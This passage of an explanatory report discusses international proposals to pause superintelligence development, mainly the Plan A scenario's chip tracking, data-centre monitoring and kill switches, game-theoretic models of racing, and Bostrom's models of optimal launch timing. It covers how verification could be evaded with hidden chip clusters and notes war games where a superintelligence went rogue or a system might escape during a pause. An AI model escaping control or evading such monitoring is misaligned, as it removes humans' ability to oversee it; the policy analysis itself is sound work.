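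One reader of the scenario asked why a secret project would need ten years for work that the open companies were about a year from finishing, when nearly all the research is public. By a rough calculation, a project with 1.5% of the chips is short of computing power by a factor of about 67. If its research speed were proportional to its chips, one year of work would take 67 years. If it could instead use public software gains of sixfold a year, it would close the gap in a little over two years. The gap would last ten years only if those gains stayed at around 1.5-fold a year. The ten-year estimate therefore depends heavily on Plan A slowing algorithmic progress for everyone.

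Lastly, chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous system, no government can be sure that other governments aren't training one. Another reader assumed that hardware and software would each get 100 to 1,000 times better in a decade. At those rates, a system that costs $1 billion to train at the start of a five-year pause would cost between $1 million and $10 million at the end.

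If alignment remains unsolved, Plan A lets the pause go on indefinitely. That is the right rule for safety, but all three problems get worse the longer the pause lasts. Governments might have to choose between lifting the ceiling before they are ready and relying on an agreement that no longer covers everyone who could break it.

### Objections

Some critics think the pause would itself create a danger. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) repeats an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips built during the pause "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, companies could turn all of them to AI research at once. Kokotajlo thinks they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. Plan A's answer is to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. The rival country could control switches that destroy them, or they could be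 built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

Larsen also discusses limiting chips instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce and leave less accumulated computing power to fuel rapid progress after the pause. One supporter of that approach thinks it could provide 15 to 30 years of extra time by itself. Ord sees a similar danger in any moratorium, because many developers might gather just below the line, ready to race once it lifted. But Ord also thinks a long moratorium might start to seem normal, discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain.

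Other critics worry that small laboratories could build a superintelligence without a giant data centre. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the decisive discovery to come from people experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. Plan A would do little to stop this because it requires companies to publish their research. A new technique might also work on models whose weights people have already downloaded. Publication can't be undone, although Plan A tries to keep everything else reversible.

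Defenders reply that most progress in algorithms needs large experiments, and one puts the share at about 90%. They also argue that companies will look less eagerly for better algorithms if they can't keep them secret. The second argument looks weak, since Google published the Transformer for anyone to use. If the 90% figure is roughly right, a ceiling enforced through data centres would control most of the danger, but a single discovery from the other 10% could get round it.

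The ceiling would also be hard to enforce in ordinary cases. One critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper on training data meant to make its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model seems slightly cleverer, though the standard benchmarks don't show it. Officials would have to decide, without an agreed scale, whether the company had exceeded the ceiling, probably while handling complaints about several other countries' models.

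The politics may be the least worked-out part. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site thinks the scenario assumes that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, though most of them do not. The commenter also asks why a frightened government wouldn't take over the AI companies, which would be simpler to promise in an election campaign than a treaty.

### The authors' own odds

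Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

The comparison with continued racing matters more. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies keep racing, so on these estimates Plan A would cut the risk from more than half to about 15%. Nobody can check either number, and both come from people who spent about a year working on the plan. Larsen points out that no rival proposal has been worked through in a public scenario in nearly as much detail. That may be partly why Plan A's flaws are easier to see. Critics who prefer another line have not yet had to say what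 would happen in each year after governments drew it.

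## Could rival companies and states all stop together?

Plan A needs the United States and China to stop at the same line at the same time. Stopping at any other line would need similar coordination, because a developer that stops alone falls behind those that continue. People often call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Conitzer checked this with a small two-player game and found that whether the label fits depends on how dangerous the players think self-improvement is, and on whether two projects are more dangerous than one.

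### Start or hold back

Two players, each a company or a country, decide separately whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each project also does expected damage d to each player. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2d. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − d and the other gets −d. If neither starts, both get 0.

Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − d whatever the other player does, so a self-interested player starts whenever d is below 1. But when d is above ½, both players are worse off if both start than if neither does. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when d is between ½ and 1.

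Outside that range there is no dilemma. At d = ¼ both players start and both gain, so neither has reason to want a treaty. At d = 3/2 a player who starts alone loses ½, so each holds back even without a treaty. Conitzer says most people at the October event on self-improvement would have put the danger much higher still. If they are right and the damage from each player adds up, a company that races has misjudged the risk and can't justify racing by pointing to its rivals.

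The assumption that the damage from each project adds up is doubtful when the damage is extinction, which can happen only once. Conitzer's other version supposes that self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no danger. If your rival has started, you may as well start too, since you already bear the risk and would gain the benefit. If your rival hasn't, and d is 3/2, you would rather hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is stable for both to start or for neither to start, and everybody prefers that neither does.

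| Expected damage from one project | If the damage adds up | If a second project adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | both start and gain ½ each | both start and gain ¾ each |
| ¾ | both start and lose ½ each (Prisoner's Dilemma) | both start and gain ¼ each |
| 3/2 | neither starts | neither starts, or both start and lose ½ each (stag hunt) |

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when d is between ⅔ and 1, and a stag hunt when d is between 1 and 2.

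In a stag hunt, nobody starting afresh would choose the bad outcome. Conitzer compares the situation to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable, where one candle could burn down both halves. If one neighbour already lights candles, the other has no reason not to. They could end up both doing so if they had always used tiny, harmless candles and the shop one day sold only huge ones. AI developers may likewise have got into the habit of racing when their systems were weaker.

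In that version, the choice depends on trust. A player who thinks d is 3/2 should hold back only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. At d = 10, being 10% sure is enough. So the more seriously governments take the danger, the less they need to trust each other, and inspections can provide some of the confidence they lack.

Conitzer gives both players the same d, but real players disagree about it. A player who thinks d is ¼ starts whatever the rival does, and a rival who thinks d is 3/2, and that a second project adds no danger, then starts too. Conitzer also assumes that a rival's success affects a player only through the shared damage. If falling behind also lowers a player's payoff by ½, the best move stays the same, but in the version where damage adds up, the Prisoner's Dilemma begins at d = ¼ instead of ½. Fear of falling behind therefore makes a treaty worth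 having even for people who think the technology is fairly safe.

### Anthropic's offer, and Howard's reply

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. For a pause to have much effect, several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The terms would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who settles disputes.

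Anthropic thinks verifying a joint halt would be harder than verifying limits on older weapons. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many harmless uses, and whoever cheats might take the lead. Inspection worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but governments needed decades to build the systems and trust it relied on.

This offer makes sense in a stag hunt, and also in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the players can detect a breach before the violator benefits from it. But Anthropic gives up nothing by making the offer until the checking systems exist, and its post doesn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would referee it. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus calls the proposal a rhetorical play ahead of the company's stock market listing. David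 Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, complains that Anthropic warns of catastrophe and then races ahead. The political economist Andrew Hall, however, found the idea less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a more specific objection in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. Howard argues that if a laboratory has the best model and believes progress should slow, it should agree not to use that model for frontier AI research but let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stand still "by definition", he says, and no single company would pull away. He accuses Anthropic of doing the opposite. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself and would rather open self-improvement to everyone, so his objection is to the mismatch between a laboratory's beliefs and its actions.

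"By definition" is too strong, because the second-placed company could use the leader's model to build a better one and take the lead. Howard's rule would then apply to the new leader, and the frontier could keep moving as the lead changed hands. But the rule would slow whoever was in front, and outsiders would need to inspect only one company to enforce it. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so the company would be giving up a lot. That makes the rule a much better test of sincerity than a promise that depends on what everyone else does.

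Anthropic's defence is that a company pausing alone mostly changes who leads. Daniel Kokotajlo questions whether the same is true of countries in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He argues that Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that the best way to slow them may be for the United States to slow itself. He suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and training, which may now take about half. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%, but hadn't worked the idea out in detail.

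### How Plan A would check

The plan assumes that the two governments don't trust each other at all. It starts with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to watch the other's companies. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would help to trace the rest. The plan estimates that these methods would find 98.5% of existing chips.

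As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the governments would then move the chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors could install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it. Kokotajlo thinks the equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Research sites would also publish logs of their work in real time, while conversations with customers stayed private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits because a company might do something reckless between visits, or persuade a few officials that it was harmless. If the logs were public, rival companies would have the skill and the motive to object.

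The United States and China would also each be able to disable the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed. Each country's chips might stop unless the other kept sending a code. Alternatively, the centres could be built in third countries, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, for example. Each side could then seize the other's centres, unless the staff destroyed the chips first, which would also disable them.

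### Where the checking could fail

Most of the attention goes to the hidden 1.5%. Kokotajlo's team worked through a case in which China puts smuggled chips in a secret site beneath a hydroelectric station, and concluded that the project would fall behind the open ones. Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to do it in a few months, and so should find the present race even more alarming. That is a good reason to prefer the agreement to no agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold.

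Even if the Chinese government has no secret project, it can't prove that to the Americans unless it knows where the smuggled chips in its country are. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or drop them.

A more basic problem is telling dangerous work from harmless work. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, lists this among the hard parts of verification. A monitor can show that a site ran the training job it declared, but someone must still judge whether the job was a safety experiment or a step towards superintelligence. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something they shouldn't. To anyone who finds that risk unacceptable, Kokotajlo recommends "Plan S", which shuts development down.

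Better algorithms would make controls on chips less effective, so one critic in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan would restrict publication, require security clearances for researchers, and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that if somebody discovered a way to run a superintelligence on little hardware, both governments would know the method, and each could use it without the other noticing.

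The switch that disables data centres is a weaker deterrent than the nuclear one it imitates. Tom Davidson objects that a country which destroys its rival's computing power must expect to lose its own, so a country that breaks the agreement may gamble that nobody will retaliate. Kokotajlo agrees that using the switch would do huge damage to the country that used it, and wants it to, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. But that damage also grows every year that the agreement succeeds. By the mid-2030s of the scenario, when AI does most of the work, the switch would shut down most of the economy of the country that pressed it, and only a near-certain catastrophe would make the threat believable.

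Kokotajlo describes how this might go wrong. A new American president likes AI, researchers have made some real progress on alignment, and companies say they can now improve their systems safely. Other governments are only half convinced, but nobody wants to wreck the world economy over a danger that probably won't materialise, so the Americans go ahead and everybody else hopes for the best. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present course, because several years of slower progress and public argument would have come first.

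Inspection also gets more complicated as more countries join. Uppsala University (2026) found that the parties inspect each other in 95% of treaties between two states, whereas 47% of treaties with many members use inspectors from an institution. This is because two countries need only one inspection arrangement, while 20 countries inspecting each other would need 190. Plan A begins with two countries and grows to include most of the world, so it would probably have to switch from mutual inspection to an institution's inspectors as it grew.

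Verification equipment is mostly at the prototype stage for now. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot that taps the network traffic of a single rack of Nvidia chips so that inspectors can rerun the computations and compare the results. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on the first workshop of its kind about verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. Scott Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years. He may be right about the devices, but inspectors would also need time to learn how people cheat them.

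### Would Washington and Beijing want it?

Toby Ord thinks the two governments could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, though he expects an immediate deal on self-improvement to be harder. He argues that today's sceptics assume the danger will stay abstract. If progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see what existing systems can do, and fear for their families and countries may persuade them where arguments about extinction did not.

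He also thinks the usual alternative, getting there first and using the lead to dominate or disarm the other side, ignores how the other side would respond. If China saw that the United States was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it would have a strong reason to strike first.

He points out that people who have thought about verification for less than a day tend to declare it impossible. During the Cold War, the Americans and Soviets had to prove that they were getting rid of bombers, and somebody eventually thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Governments might similarly destroy equal numbers of chips in front of each other, or build chips that stop working if they can't report their location.

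The weakest step is the assumption that people will see the danger in time. Ord himself warns that self-improvement could compress five years of progress into one and skip the smaller accidents from which people usually learn. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number of them the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually too late, after a superintelligence had gone rogue.

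China's interest in a deal is also uncertain. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably believe that time is on their side, and wouldn't sign while they did. They might change their minds if they came to fear losing control or decided they couldn't catch up. Plan A offers them access to American algorithms, and in return the United States keeps its lead in chips. Kokotajlo considers the terms negotiable.

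Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that being able to check an agreement doesn't make it politically possible. An American president can't simply command private laboratories, reorganise data centres and bind the country for a decade, because Congress, the courts and the owners all have a say. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this view. On Lawfare's podcast in August, he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, and said that serious rules at home would be easier to pass and would make the deal more likely.

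Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause partly because he is concerned about legitimacy. Under a moratorium, those who want to build superintelligence must justify building it, which Ord thinks would be very hard if less than half of humanity wanted it. A pause with a fixed end date also has a practical flaw, because everyone can prepare for the day it ends. Ord accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash. To keep computing power from piling up during a moratorium, he suggests extending the limits to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

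However, a ban with no end date gives the most impatient government a reason to leave. Plan A falls between the two. It has a target date, but the ceiling is lifted only if governments are satisfied that the systems are safe. Each country regulates its own companies, other countries monitor this and raise objections, and diplomats argue over them, with no single world regulator to decide. This is a realistic answer to Anthropic's question about who adjudicates, but not a very reassuring one.

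### Obedient systems in many hands

Agreements like these are mostly meant to stop people from building systems they can't control. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, considers the case where alignment works and the systems do what their owners tell them. Herd expects this kind of alignment first, because it looks easier than giving a system good values of its own and because the people in charge of AI projects like power.

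If nobody prevents others from building systems that can improve themselves, more and more people will have one. Herd fears that somebody will eventually tell theirs to hide, build up its abilities and attack. Whoever moves first probably wins, so everybody has a reason to move early. Herd calls this a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and only one round, since the losers get no chance to retaliate.

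The risk of an attack rises sharply with the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of attacking in any year. With five holders, the chance of ten years without an attack is about 60%. With 50, it is under 1%. Herd notes that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with only nine countries holding them.

The proposed remedy is for the first holder to block everybody else, which writers on AI safety call a pivotal act. One reader objected that Herd's argument was inconsistent, because if the first attacker can win, the first holder must be able to block the rest. Herd replied that decent people hesitate to sabotage other countries' projects and risk a war, even when they could succeed, so the person who finally acts may be the worst one rather than the first. After the discussion, Herd came to think that the first holders probably would try to block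 the others, even at considerable risk.

Herd hopes they would do it as a small group, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely, enforce the ban with as little force as possible, and then work on a system with good values. Unlike in the treaty, enforcement would come before consent. Ord's warning about a pre-emptive strike applies fully here, because rivals would see the bloc forming. Nothing would stop the group from improving its own system in the meantime, and its members would be asking everyone else to trust them with a power they would deny to others.

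Plan A deals with the same danger differently. It calls for many companies in many countries to reach the same level, but would avoid the spread that Herd fears by keeping the models in audited data centres. People could use the models without possessing them, and nobody could secretly set one to improving itself. This protection would last only as long as the audits continued.

### What anyone has signed

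Calls for a ban have multiplied since 2025. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for what Ord terms a moratorium, prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it.

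A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) set out fuller terms. The United States and China would lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs, track chips and outlaw research leading towards superintelligence. People would keep the AI they already had.

Some of the pressure now comes from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Kokotajlo also describes a petition by about 1,000 employees of AI companies, who want governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown internationally. He says OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it.

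Governments have gone less far. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. All six companies are American, and none of these steps requires any of them to stop.

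On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, and as announced it has no limit on capability and no trigger for a pause. But independent checks in several countries would provide one of the things that Anthropic says a pause needs.

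## How long is it worth waiting?

A pause gives people time to make superintelligence safer, but some of them will die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), tries to calculate how long a delay would be justified despite these deaths. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

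Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He doesn't claim that this view is right overall, and he leaves the interests of people who might be born later for another paper.

### The simplest case

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose a superintelligence cured ageing, so that everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average, and most would eventually die in accidents. If P is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

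(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any P below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people already have. If the new medicine added only 20 years to those 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The formula also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which one reader questioned. If only one person in 100 got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 25%.

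### What a year of waiting costs

People can also launch later, once safety research has reduced the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, and research cuts the risk from launching by a fixed fraction each year.

Suppose the risk of dying from the launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four in five of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting cuts it by five points, and only a little over 1% of people die who would otherwise have survived, so a longer delay is worthwhile.

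The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and s is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is below | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
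| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

The figure of 31 years is a reader's correction from the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, because Bostrom's table has a misprint there. Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research progresses quickly, a short delay is enough, and waiting doesn't reduce the risk if research makes no progress.

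The model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but the actual figure is about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the population. The average person can have 40 years left even at this lower rate because most people die old. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, using the real death rate lowers the launch threshold from 19% to 6 or 7%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay is then roughly ten years instead of eight months.

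### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time. The first counts each year of life 3% less for every year that it lies in the future. 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so a successful launch would give people less than twice what they already have, instead of 35 times as much.

In the next refinement, life after launch is twice as good as life now, which favours launching sooner. But even if life after launch were infinitely good, that would not justify launching immediately however high the risk, because the better that life would be, the more it matters to survive to reach it.

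The third accounts for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would risk death to double their lifespan only if the chance of success were above 60%.

The rows below add these refinements in turn. The thresholds in the second column follow from Bostrom's formulas.

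| Model | Launching now beats never launching below | Best delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% | 50% risk, falling 1% | 80% risk, falling 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| And life twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | none | 27.1 years |
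| And diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that the refinements don't overturn the basic pattern. That is fair when safety improves by 10% a year or more, because the best delay then changes by only a few years. When safety improves by 1% a year, the best delay at 50% risk goes from nothing to 29 years, back to nothing, and then to four years as the model is refined. Nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the risk, so we can't tell which case applies.

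Even the best time to launch can be very dangerous. In the last row, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year is still about 21% at the model's best launch time.

The curve for diminishing value is gentle. Its parameter, 0.26, is far below most estimates of θ, the corresponding parameter in the economists' models of AI and growth. θ applies to consumption rather than years of life, so the two numbers measure different things. But the health economists' estimates concern lives of ordinary length, and applying them to 1,400 years is a big step.

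### Priority to the worse off

An average delay hides conflicts between people who have different amounts of time left to live. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left would do best with a launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left would prefer to wait nearly 13 years.

Many philosophers think helping people matters more the worse off they are. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. He doesn't put a number on the effect.

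The conclusion would reverse if a life were complete at about 70, since the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that idea and points to a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but the study didn't measure what risk to their grandchildren they would accept. Bostrom thinks concerns about family roughly cancel out, because young people also worry about their parents.

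### Reach the capability, then pause

So far, safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after a superintelligence became possible but before people put it into full use. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it, and perhaps use it to help with the research. Progress would then slow down because they would solve the easiest problems first.

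In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to about 14% after the first stage and 10.5% after the second, but only to about 8% after the third. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

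If safety research is slow before the capability exists, it can be better to reach the capability sooner and then pause, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the capability is ten years away by default, the risk starts at 50%, and safety improves by only 5% a year in the meantime. In the model, the best choice would be to reach the capability immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

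These pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the result depends on rates that Bostrom chose for illustration. The model also leaves out any danger from the system during the pause, although an untrustworthy system might escape or be stolen. The fast early stage is less likely if auditing gets harder as AI models improve, as Pachocki expects.

In Bostrom's final model, the launch date depends on test results. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. In the scenario above, even these weak tests reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about five.

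### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make things worse. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes that outsiders can't see. Enforcement might require a dangerous amount of state control. And a temporary ban might become permanent, because there is always some reason to put off a frightening step.

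He is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but it gives very little time, since he estimates that any current lead is only a few months.

One forum critic replied that most of these describe pauses that fail, and are no argument against one that works. That is a fair point about the list, but governments have to choose a pause without knowing whether it will work. Even a successful pause also carries the risk of becoming permanent.

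### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that P can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. A forum reader pointed out that, on this reading, the simple formula justifies a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find that monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 97% risk of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

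Bostrom replied that the simple formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that a lottery leaves people with very unequal lives.

The reader replied that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic model says it is best to launch when the risk is still 32%, which gives an average life expectancy of 774 years. Anybody who would refuse to kill 32% of people for that result needs a reason other than expected years of life. Rights and consent are such reasons, and they also count against a deliberate launch.

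### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000.

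In the comparison with surgery, one patient chooses and bears the risk, but a launch is more like a surgeon operating on everyone because some patients asked for it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection on the forum and added that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it, and that processes far from ideal will probably decide the outcome anyway. His reply is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about who may act on the result.

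### Medicine without superintelligence

The calculation would also change if medicine improved without superintelligence. If people could expect 80 more years instead of 40, the simple threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%, but with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay would rise from eight months to about six and a half years.

Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify waiting longer. He thinks a launch 50 years from now might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%. Critics on the forum complain that he models the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late.

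That reply also supports a pause like Plan A's, since AI at the level of top human experts could do a great deal of medical research, although drug trials would still take time. During the pause, patients would miss out on whatever a superintelligence's medicine could add to that AI's medicine, which is a smaller loss than having only today's medicine.

### When future people count

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (An existential risk is one that could cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.) He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up 1% of it, the same share that a one-point risk of extinction would take away on average.

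In the 2026 model, starting from a risk of 20%, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about six months. The 2003 argument gave a different answer because it counted different people. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, notes that the 2003 argument was for risk-neutral total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the total wellbeing of everybody who will ever live, and a gamble by its average result. On that view, extinction prevents an enormous number of good lives, while on the person-affecting view it only shortens the lives of the roughly eight billion people who exist, who would all die within about a century anyway.

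Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the person-affecting view is a hopeless guide to policy, because earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that it may be one part of a more complicated moral view. He also thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to counting every possible future person equally. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

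Even a small concern for future people can make a much longer wait worthwhile. Another forum reader asked how long people would wait if they would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6%, and people alive today could still expect about 1,000 more years of life.

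The long-term view doesn't justify waiting forever, because other things could destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021), in which the wait should end when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by less than the risk that year adds from other sources. Suppose the other risks add up to 0.1% a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait should last about 29 years. If the other risks were 1% a year, it should last only about eight.

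## What state of the world would be safe to stop in?

Someone who gives moral weight to future people may think it worth waiting decades before launching a superintelligence, but only if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. They need a state of the world in which people can safely stop for a long time.

At such a resting point, little more can go wrong and people can still choose among many futures. People have never agreed on a final destination, the best world they could reach. They could still agree on a resting point, just as doctors who disagree about how to cure a patient can agree to stabilize the patient first.

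### Low risk that stays low

A safe stopping point needs what Toby Ord calls existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The forum post *What is existential security* collects the main passages on it from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord counts as an existential catastrophe not only extinction but any permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse or a tyranny from which people could never recover.

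Keeping the risk low is the hard part. At a constant risk of 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has existed so far. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81%, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be about 90%. A constant risk is acceptable only if it is tiny, such as one chance in 100 trillion each year, which would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

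A world can therefore be quite safe today and still be a bad place to stop. Ord thinks a falling risk is easier to achieve than it sounds, partly because some work, such as building institutions that investigate new dangers, protects every later century at once. Inventors may also run out of dangerous new technologies to discover. This second reason complicates the case for halting AI at a fixed level, because a halt would delay that point.

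### A stop on the way

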